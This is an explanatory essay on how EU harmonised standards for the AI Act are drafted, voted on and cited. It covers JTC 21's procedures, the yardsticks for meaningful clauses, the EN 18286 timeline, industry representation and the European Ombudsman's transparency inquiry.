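# Can standards bodies write meaningful requirements for the behaviour of AI systems?

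## What is a harmonised standard, and when is its requirement meaningful?

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a private standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. Like other technical standards, it consists of numbered clauses, which may set the width of a strap, the steps of a test or the contents of a manual, but it also has a particular legal effect. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step called citation, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EU laws on toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices all rely on harmonised standards.

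The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the same method. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Such a system must reach an appropriate level of robustness, meaning how well it keeps working correctly under errors, faults, unusual inputs or attack, and people must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act gives no figure for either. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies whose members are national standards bodies and committees, to supply the detail. The Commission's FAQ on AI standards lists ten areas in which it has requested standards, from risk management and data quality to accuracy, robustness and human oversight. JTC 21, a joint committee that the two bodies set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. If its clauses leave the hard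 decisions to the companies that build the systems, the Act's goals will stay broad in practice.

### Essential requirements and technical detail

Until the 1980s the European Community wrote technical specifications into its directives product by product, and progress was slow. In 1985 it adopted the "New Approach", which the European Commission summarised in its reply to the European Ombudsman's September 2025 questions about the AI standards. Legislation contains only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards contain the technical details. For instance, EU law on protective equipment requires a helmet to absorb enough shock to prevent injury. The standard specifies how hard a shock, on what surface, and how much of it may reach the head.

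In 2008, a legislative package called the New Legislative Framework turned this practice into a template. Its main part, Decision No 768/2008/EC, contains model articles that lawmakers can copy into each new product law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the wording of the Commission's first AI proposal to that Decision. The Act's main enforcers also come from product law. They are the national market surveillance authorities that police products on sale. The paper saw a tension in this borrowing, because the proposal combined the removal of trade barriers with broad concerns about fundamental rights. A template built around product safety is less useful for software that ranks job applicants, which can do serious harm without physically injuring anyone.

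Under the template, a manufacturer works out which EU laws apply, designs the product to meet their essential requirements, and compiles technical documentation showing how it meets them. The product then undergoes a conformity assessment, which the manufacturer carries out itself for many products. For riskier ones, the law may require a notified body, an organisation that a state has designated to assess products before sale. Finally, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the law, sometimes backed by a notified body's check, rather than a licence from a public authority.

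### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a cited harmonised standard, or to part of one, is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) may show compliance in some other way, but it then has to build the whole argument itself. If it uses a cited standard, the burden of proof shifts to the public authorities, which must disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's FAQ. A market surveillance authority that overcomes the presumption can act against a system it finds unsafe or otherwise in breach of the Act, even if the provider followed every clause of the standard.

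The words "to the extent" limit the presumption in practice. Every harmonised standard should have an annex, usually called Annex Z, with a table that maps its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. Where the table has no entry, there is no presumption. The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), a guide for its officials, adds that clauses with no bearing on the legal requirements confer no presumption either. If a standard covers less than its annex indicates, the Commission can refuse to cite it, or cite it with a notice that excludes the presumption for the requirements in question.

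Even a respected standard on the right subject may not qualify. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had examined ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's requirement that providers run a quality management system, because its concept of risk and overall objective differ fundamentally from those of the Act. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard.

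### Which AI systems are high-risk

*Article 6* of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The second depends on the system's use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice.

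An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes that judgement itself, and must document it and register the system. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the Commission's draft guidelines, putting a person in charge of the final decision does not by itself change the classification, because human involvement counts towards compliance but does not alter the purpose the provider intends for the system.

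The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules in July 2026. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), expects this to narrow the high-risk category. The regulation also took machinery out of the part of Annex I to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the AI Act's harmonised standards will give machinery the presumption of conformity too.

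The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay in the standards as one of their reasons. In theory, the standards are voluntary and the essential requirements can apply on their own, but the lawmakers evidently did not think that companies could comply at reasonable cost without the standards.

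### When a standard removes the outside check

For most high-risk systems in Annex III, no outsider examines the product before sale. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires "internal control" for seven of the eight areas, whether or not the provider has used harmonised standards. Annex VI sets out the procedure, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and checks its design and development process. The Commission can bring notified bodies into these areas later.

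Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people from their faces, follow a different rule, and who checks them depends on the standards. A provider that has applied the harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. A provider must use a notified body if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) exist, if it has applied a standard only in part or not at all, or if common specifications exist and it has not applied them. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines the restricted part. For systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

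A similar rule applies to some products in Annex I. EU toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. For a toy that contains high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

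This arrangement makes sense if the standard is demanding, because a precise clause with a precise test can replace much of an outside examiner's work. But a vague standard for biometric systems could leave the public worse off than no standard at all, because it would let the provider meet some loose clauses and assess itself when a notified body would otherwise have to examine the system. The Commission's power to restrict a citation is the safeguard against this, so the public's protection depends heavily on how strictly the Commission reads the clauses.

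### Design, performance and process requirements

Clauses in standards come in three broad kinds, and a bicycle helmet can illustrate them all.

A design requirement prescribes how a product is built, for example by setting a minimum width for a helmet's chin strap. Anyone with a ruler can check this, but the requirement limits makers to one solution and protects riders only if the drafters were right about what makes a strap hold.

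A performance requirement states what a product must achieve in a specified test. To test a helmet, for example, a laboratory fits it to a dummy head, drops both from a set height onto a steel anvil, and measures the head's deceleration, which must stay below a set limit. The maker may use any material or shape as long as the helmet passes.

A process requirement sets out what the maker must do, document or decide, but doesn't set a result that the product must achieve. Under such a requirement, the helmet maker must consider how riders might misuse the helmet, decide which kinds of misuse to guard against, and record its reasons. A careful maker and a careless one can both comply while selling very different helmets.

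All three can appear in an AI standard. A clause that required a stop button would be a design requirement, and one that capped the error rate on a specified set of distorted images would be a performance requirement. A clause that requires the provider to test for robustness but lets it choose the disturbances, the measure and the pass mark is harder to classify. It is a process requirement because the provider sets the number it has to meet, although it resembles a performance requirement in using a test with a numerical result.

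### Four questions for a clause

CEN, CENELEC and the Commission agreed on a checklist for the outside consultants who review harmonised standards, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it would base its own final review of the AI standards on it. Under criterion 1.2.14, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Criterion 1.2.17 requires reproducible and appropriate tests, so that a company can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Criterion 1.2.18 limits requirements to the product's design and properties and, like CENELEC's drafting rules, prohibits requirements on a company's competence or resources. When a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the draft AI standards in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail of the technical requirements.

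The checklist concerns the wording of a clause and the quality of its test. It has much less to do with whether the product ends up safe, or with what happens to a company that fails. A fuller yardstick needs four questions:

1. Does the clause leave no room for arbitrary choice?
2. Can a third party verify it by a reproducible test?
3. Does passing the test track safety in use?
4. Does failing it have consequences?

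A clause leaves room for arbitrary choice if two competent engineers can follow it faithfully and still disagree about what the product must do, as with "The strap shall be sufficiently strong". Under the European Commission's 2016 guidance, reviewers may conclude that a harmonised standard sets no specification, and so cannot satisfy the legal requirement, if it relies on another standard whose use calls for "further risk assessment or other subjective decision-making".

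A test is reproducible if a different laboratory can run it on the same product and get the same result. The test also needs a pass mark. Under the 2016 guidance, a standard has a fault of coverage if it supplies "only an assessment method" without the result to be achieved. A helmet standard that fully described the drop test but set no limit on deceleration would have this fault. An AI standard that explained how to measure robustness but let the provider choose the acceptable score would appear to have it too. One such fault should normally block citation, or at least lead to a notice that removes the presumption for the requirement concerned.

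Whether passing a test predicts safety in use is an empirical question that careful drafting can't settle. If the laboratory always drops the helmet straight down but riders mostly hit the road at an angle, the test could be perfectly reproducible and still favour the wrong helmet. Similarly, an AI system that reads scans well from the hospitals in its test data may do worse on scans from another hospital's machines. The checklist partly addresses this by requiring tests to be "appropriate", but according to the 2016 guidance, the Commission's review does not replace a proper risk assessment, and citation rests on "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty". Better evidence comes from accidents, recalls and field studies, after the standard is in use.

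The consequences of failing a clause depend on the type of system. A provider of a biometric system that cannot meet part of a harmonised standard must bring in a notified body, which can refuse a certificate. A provider of recruitment software that fails the same clause at first loses little more than the presumption of conformity for that requirement. It can still argue that it meets the Act by other means, sign its declaration and sell the product. If an authority later investigates, it can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and fines can follow.

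A fair objection to this yardstick is that it favours performance requirements over process requirements, some of which the Act itself imposes. Providers must run a risk management system and a quality management system, and a standard for either will consist largely of things for the company to do. The Commission's guidance excludes management system requirements from harmonised standards unless the Commission has requested them, as it has for AI. A process clause can therefore be lawful and still score badly on the four questions, though its score also depends on how the drafters write it. If a clause requires the provider to run a named test before every release and keep the inputs and results, an outsider can re-run the test. An outsider checking a clause that requires the provider to "consider" robustness can only inspect a document, and almost any document would satisfy the clause.

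## How is a harmonised standard drafted and approved?

A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission asks the standards bodies for a list of standards and sets deadlines. The Commission made its first request for AI standards in 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the AI Act, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request. They accept one by a vote in their Technical Boards, where delegates of the national members oversee the whole standards programme.

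CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) set out the steps that follow. Each requested standard becomes a separate project, which at least five national members must commit to join. A rule called standstill then bars all members, with few exceptions, from publishing a new national standard on the subject without the Technical Board's permission. This keeps a country from setting its own standard while the others negotiate.

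### From first draft to final text

JTC 21 gives each draft to a working group. National members appoint most of the group's experts. These experts serve in a personal capacity, but the regulations advise them to know their country's position so that the draft does not fail later. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but don't take part in the drafting.

Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A working group can therefore turn a requirement into a recommendation by changing "shall" to "should".

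National members, rather than the experts who write the text, vote on its adoption. Each member usually forms its position in a "mirror committee", which follows the work of the European committee and gathers the views of industry, public authorities and civil society at home. In its voting guide, *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, CEN asks each member to reflect the balance of those views, and to abstain if it cannot reach a national position or has no expertise.

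Once the working group has finished, JTC 21's chair decides whether the draft has enough consensus to go to the national members. CEN defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. This is less strict than unanimity, which means that nobody votes against. A draft that some people still dislike can have consensus if the chair judges that they have stopped fighting it, that their objection is minor, or that they are not an important part of the interests concerned. If consensus proves impossible, the committee can decide by a majority of its national members and record the remaining opposition.

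The draft, now marked prEN, then goes to enquiry. For twelve weeks, national members collect public comments and vote on the draft. The committee must decide how to respond to every comment, which is called comment resolution. It then normally sends a revised text to a formal vote, but it can also hold a second enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes, it may skip the formal vote and publish. If the draft still lacks consensus after a second enquiry, the committee cannot hold a third. It must drop the draft or consider a lesser document, such as a Technical Specification, which can exist alongside conflicting national standards. A Technical Specification cannot become a harmonised standard because it is not a European Standard.

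The formal vote lasts eight weeks. Members vote for or against the final text without conditions, or abstain. The committee can correct only obvious editorial errors, although the Technical Board may exceptionally allow a limited technical change to prevent a deficient standard. The committee holds all other comments until the next revision. CEN also asks a member that voted yes at enquiry not to switch to no unless the text has changed substantially or the consultant who checks it against EU law has assessed it negatively. Most of the bargaining is therefore over before the formal vote begins.

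### How the votes count

Each JTC 21 project is led by either CEN or CENELEC and follows that body's voting rules. Each national member has one vote, and abstentions do not count. Under CEN's rules, a draft needs at least 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. Under CENELEC's rules, a draft needs a simple majority of the votes cast and 71% of the weighted votes, with weights ranging from 3 for Iceland and Malta to 29 for the largest countries.

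Both bodies also have members from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), including the British and Turkish standards bodies. A 2022 EU regulation limited these members' influence over standards that the Commission has requested. To apply it, CEN and CENELEC began counting votes twice on 10 July 2023, once for all members and once for EEA members alone (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a draft passes if the EEA members approve it, even if the full membership does not. If the full membership approves the draft but the EEA members do not, the Technical Board discusses it. If the board cannot agree, its EEA members decide by a weighted vote.

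The population rule makes large countries hard to overrule. On the 2026 figures, Germany and France have about a third of the EEA members' population. If every EEA member voted, those two could not quite defeat a CEN draft in the EEA count on their own, but they could with Austria or Belgium. A committee therefore has good reason to settle large countries' objections before the vote.

After a positive vote, the Technical Board ratifies the standard and sets the dates for national adoption. Every national member, even one that voted against the standard, must then adopt the text unchanged, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. However, if a draft passed only on the EEA count, members from outside the EEA are bound only if they voted for it. The Commission decides separately, after its own assessment, whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

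### Texts from ISO and IEC

Before work begins on a European standard, CEN and CENELEC must check whether there is international work they could use. CEN cooperates with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, and CENELEC with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) under the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016. The European bodies can adopt a published international standard, with or without changes, or offer new work to the international body, which develops the text while both sides vote on it in parallel.

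JTC 21 has used both routes. It adopted the ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology in 2023, and it is developing a standard on logging, the automatic recording of events in an AI system, with ISO and IEC in the lead. This policy is meant to reduce divergence and speed up delivery, according to a project list attached to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for people following JTC 21's work. But the international route can be slow. ISO registered the logging draft on 17 September 2025, but the ballot was not due to open until 18 November, after translation.

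In 2024, JTC 21 declined joint development of the standards on risk management and trustworthiness (which includes robustness and human oversight). The newsletter attributes this to "the specificities of the European context". The Commission's objection to ISO/IEC 42001, that its concept of risk differs from the Act's, suggests what those specificities were. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a text negotiated for worldwide use need not treat risk in the same way. Writing its own standards also lets JTC 21 control later revisions, whereas ISO and IEC decide when to review the texts Europe adopts from them. JTC 21 therefore had to negotiate two of its most contentious standards largely from scratch.

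### What disagreement does to a draft

If national members disagree about a number, such as the highest error rate a system may have, the committee can keep negotiating, which takes time. It can also let the provider choose the number, or require the provider only to document how it chose it. The last two options produce process requirements, and they are tempting because no country has to give way. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether JTC 21 has done this, because CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the committees.

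There is good evidence of delay. In late 2025 the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. It had also set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks until 2026 so that it could finish the main standard sooner. Commission officials told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, so disagreement may not be the main cause.

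There is less evidence about numerical thresholds. The 2024 project list includes a possible standard on "Guidelines and requirements for accuracy threshold definition". This title suggests rules for choosing a threshold more than a threshold itself. The working group decided against a separate standard and moved the subject into the trustworthiness draft, noting that it still had to agree the scope and depth with the Commission.

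The same list names Piercosma Bisconti as that draft's editor. Bisconti and Galisai have since argued that a general AI standard cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to specify methods of testing and the evidence a provider must keep, with separate "profiles" setting the numbers for each sector. This is a serious technical argument, so a missing number does not by itself show that negotiations failed. But until someone writes the profiles, the provider still has to choose the number.

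A country that wanted a stricter text cannot easily tighten it afterwards, because under the standstill rule its national standards body may not add requirements within the scope of a European Standard. If JTC 21 does not specify an error rate, the German or French version cannot specify one either.

### The October 2025 measures

The Commission had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay, and their Technical Boards adopted what they called an exceptional package at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes its two main parts. First, JTC 21 was to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Second, a draft that received a positive vote at enquiry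 could be published without a formal vote. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

A committee can normally skip the formal vote only if it has considered the comments and accepted no technical changes. The second measure in the October package lets it postpone the comments to the next version of the standard and publish the draft as it stands.

Some experts in JTC 21's working groups objected, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter, and the chair drew up an implementation plan meant to take their concerns into account. They may have objected because a working group has less influence over a nearly finished text than over one it has written itself. The shortcut also makes the enquiry vote harder for national members. Normally a member that finds a serious but fixable flaw can press the committee to correct it before the formal vote. If the committee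 may skip that vote, the member must either vote no and risk further delay or accept the flaw in the first edition. CEN's voting guide already advised members to vote yes only if they could accept the draft without their comments being adopted, but the October package made that advice much more important.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They said every draft would still go through the working groups and an open enquiry, and JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. The Commission backed the package in November. Outsiders could still comment under the shortcut, but their comments could not improve the first edition. If the Commission cited that edition, providers could rely on it until a revised one replaced it.

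### EN 18286 from draft to citation

EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems, was the first standard written for the AI Act to complete the procedure. JTC 21 had adopted the project by September 2024, and the working group agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025. According to iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *prEN 18286*, the enquiry ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National timetables can differ. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published a German and English edition of the draft on 20 February, after the European enquiry had closed, and took public comments until 20 April.

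The next vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to that month, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. The later date is probably when the standard was ratified. BSI, the UK's national standards body, announced the British version on 23 July, the day it came out, and the German edition is dated September. The Commission's citation of the standard and the resulting presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October 2026, just under a year after the enquiry opened.

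EN 18286 did not use the October shortcut, even though its enquiry began two weeks after the Technical Boards had approved the shortcut. The catalogue entry for the final standard, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the stage reached on 11 June as "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", so the standard went through a formal vote. JTC 21 also changed the text after the enquiry. The enquiry draft's scope referred to organisations that provide AI systems, and the final version adds that the standard is mainly for those that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. Under the shortcut, that change would have had to wait for the next version. Comment resolution and the formal vote, which the shortcut would have removed, took twenty weeks in total.

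## Who writes the standards?

Only some of the participants who can help draft a JTC 21 standard have a say in the national votes on it.

### Drafters and voters

To become an expert, a person normally joins a national standards body and asks it to send them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, reports in *Bias baked in* (2025) that members pay the national body a fee and that experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. The work also takes a lot of time. In March 2025 JTC 21 issued a paper with tips for managing the stress of heavy workloads, according to ETUC's April 2025 newsletter. Most people can do this work only if an employer pays for their hours, and employers are more likely to pay if the standard will affect their business.

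JTC 21 divides the drafting among working groups, according to the same newsletter. Working Group 1 coordinates, and Working Group 2 writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Working Group 3 handles engineering subjects such as datasets, bias and logging. Working Group 4 handles the trustworthiness framework, and Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity.

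Each group has a convenor, who runs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus. Each project has an editor, who keeps the text and makes the agreed changes. Neither can impose a clause, but both have more influence than an ordinary expert. Whoever submits text first also has more influence. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often starts as an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on AI risk can submit it, and will have less to change if the standard stays close to that policy.

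Very few people may write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC decided to give the most delayed drafts to a few experts who were already active. This was a sensible way to speed up the work, but it favoured people who had already been able to spare the time.

National members cast the votes, so influence over a vote starts in their mirror committees. Few countries publish the membership of these committees. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members it could find, and more than half of those in France, Britain and the Netherlands came from industry. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch, whereas a small German firm can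 join only DIN.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations at JTC 21's plenary meetings. The rules require a head of delegation to present the national committee's agreed position. However, one JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can support a proposal half-heartedly, or abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

The number of people a company sends matters in the working groups too, even though these groups don't vote on adoption. Another expert recalled watching people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". If a convenor knows only each speaker's name and country when judging consensus, they could easily mistake one company's view for seven independent ones.

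Two kinds of participant take part without a vote: stakeholder organisations and European Commission observers. Stakeholder organisations, such as consumer or trade union bodies, can send experts to argue over the text. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that seven of its officials were on JTC 21's register, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is put into practice. These observers don't draft the text, but their advice carries weight because they can warn a group early that the Commission is unlikely to cite its draft.

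### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved and a few from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

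More than half of the company representatives were European, but most European companies had only one representative. Nearly a quarter worked for US corporations, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM and two from Amazon. The Chinese company Huawei also had four.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It added that the register held more than 200 experts and that no official statistics existed yet. On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group launched a questionnaire asking working group experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. Thirteen months after its response to CEO, the Commission told the Ombudsman that the results showed civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made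 up more than half of the experts.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| Method | LinkedIn searches and other public material | Experts answered questions about themselves |
| People counted | 143 | Not stated in the Commission's reply |
| Companies | 38% | Not stated |
| Consultancies | 17% | Not stated |
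| Academia and think tanks | 16% | Part of a group that makes up "more than half" |
| Civil society | 9% | Part of the same group |

Both counts could be accurate. The simplest explanation for the difference is that they classify consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, on the grounds that they need not declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. A self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". In Corporate Europe Observatory's data, 65 of the 143 people came from neither companies nor consultancies. If those 65 all belong in the Commission's four categories, moving seven of the 24 consultants into those categories would turn the corporate majority into a minority.

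People missing from the count could also explain the difference. If the register held 200 experts and all 143 names were on it, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 57. Depending on who those 57 were, companies and consultancies could have made up from 39% to 68% of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias in who reports their membership online. That seems too confident, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise this work on LinkedIn and civil servants have little reason to.

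The questionnaire has a similar problem. The Commission gave neither a response rate nor definitions of the categories. A union official and a consumer representative now lead the task group that sent it out, and people who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer. The results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, which requires a login, so outsiders cannot check this.

The committee may also have changed between the two counts. The EU has paid for experts from civil society, universities and small firms to take part, and the EU-funded project EUACT-AI invited applications for this funding until 27 March 2025. That deadline fell about two weeks after the questionnaire went out, so those recruits probably explain little of its result.

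Neither count measures activity. An expert who joined to receive documents counts the same as one who writes half a clause. Better data would list every registered expert with their employer and, for consultants, their client. It would also show who attended meetings, who submitted comments, and which comments changed the text. CEN and CENELEC should already have much of this, because their minutes record attendance and the committees must decide how to respond to comments. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that the platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, so someone would have to ask the experts about their employers and clients.

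### The four publicly funded groups

An EU regulation of 2012 gives small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers a right to representation in European standard-setting. One organisation for each receives EU money to take part. People in the field call them "Annex III organisations", after the annex that lists the criteria they must meet. (This is an annex to the standardisation regulation and has nothing to do with the AI Act's Annex III of high-risk uses.)

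The Commission gave the Ombudsman their average yearly grants, which cover all their standards work and not just AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
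| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness task group |

SBS has the most important position of the four. As convenor of Working Group 2, it runs the meetings on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, areas that include some of the main standards the Commission requested. This complicates the claim that large technology companies control the committee. But SBS represents businesses, some of which will have to comply with the standards. A small provider has good reason to want clauses that are clear and cheap to follow, and it may not want a demanding test any more than Microsoft does. Counting SBS with the trade unions as a "societal" voice would therefore overstate how many participants represent the people AI systems might harm.

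ETUC has the smallest grant, and its work shows how a stakeholder group takes part without a vote. Slides from a January event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026) describe a standardisation committee of trade union delegates that meets twice a year to set the political direction, with task forces for individual subjects, including AI. In June 2025, two drafts from Working Group 2 went to an internal ballot. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that the AI task force met on 13 June, agreed joint comments and sent them to the working group. Both drafts received a substantial number of comments, so the working group had many others to consider alongside the union's.

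ANEC has no vote, so it has tried to work through the national bodies. In April 2025 it set up a task force of consumer and civil society representatives, offered them training in AI and standards, and planned for the group to be active at national level. Several organisations outside the four also take part in JTC 21, including 5Rights, a children's rights group; Equinet, a network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

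Opinions differ on whether the money is enough. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system concluded that EU funding grew between 2015 and 2023 and mostly offsets the four organisations' costs. It also found that the length of the process, the cost of taking part, and a lack of awareness and skills still held the organisations back. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other organisations, calls for more funding and simpler access.

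Extra grants would pay for more people in the working groups, where the four organisations can already speak. The grants would have less effect on the final decision, because a national member can vote for a text that all four oppose. Spending the money on the mirror committees might therefore achieve more.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that the Commission had not done enough to make the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. It wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws and policies. Under such rules, the Commission would publish experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclosed their clients. Minutes and working documents would be public, and interests would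 be better balanced.

The European Ombudsman's letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* opened inquiry 1974/2025 on 26 September. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. She also found it hard to reconcile the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards, or for how standards bodies produce them, with recent court rulings.

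In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the result, but rejected most of the proposed rules. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission's best argument was that the same rule would force JTC 21 to exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them many of the people who know which tests are feasible and how systems fail. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and a clause their engineers can't apply won't protect anyone. Losing this expertise is a serious concern because Commission officials blamed the committee's delays largely on a shortage of it.

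But this argument for letting industry take part does not justify hiding who takes part. Experts could declare their employers and still take part. The complaint's demand that consultants name their clients would not exclude anyone either, although some clients might stop sending them.

The Commission also defended confidentiality in its January 2025 response, citing copyright and the protection of personal data. It pointed out that anyone can ask to join through a national body and then see the documents. It told the Ombudsman that disclosing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, and free drafts might reduce their sales. The Commission added that a draft has no legal effect before citation, and that the public can read and comment on it at the enquiry stage.

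Confidentiality can also help experts compromise. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a competitor's test is better, or that their employer's product would fail it, if nobody will repeat the remark outside. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct protects this candour, but it is narrower than Corporate Europe Observatory's report suggests. The report quotes a duty to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The fuller text in the Commission's reply applies this duty to people using information that is not in the official minutes, unless they have consent. The duty stops participants from telling outsiders who said what, but does not appear to stop CEN and CENELEC from publishing a membership list.

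The need for candour is a good reason not to publish verbatim minutes, copyright and commercial interest are reasons to hold back draft text, and data protection is a reason to be careful with individuals' names. None of these is a reason not to publish a table showing how many experts in each working group come from each kind of employer, with the response rate and the definitions. Even the task group's questionnaire could supply most of the data for that table.

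CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, is in some ways unusually open for a standards committee. It has a public website and a LinkedIn group, and the ETUC newsletter has about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024 the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a "dashboard" showing the progress of several dozen projects, which he called highly unusual for a committee.

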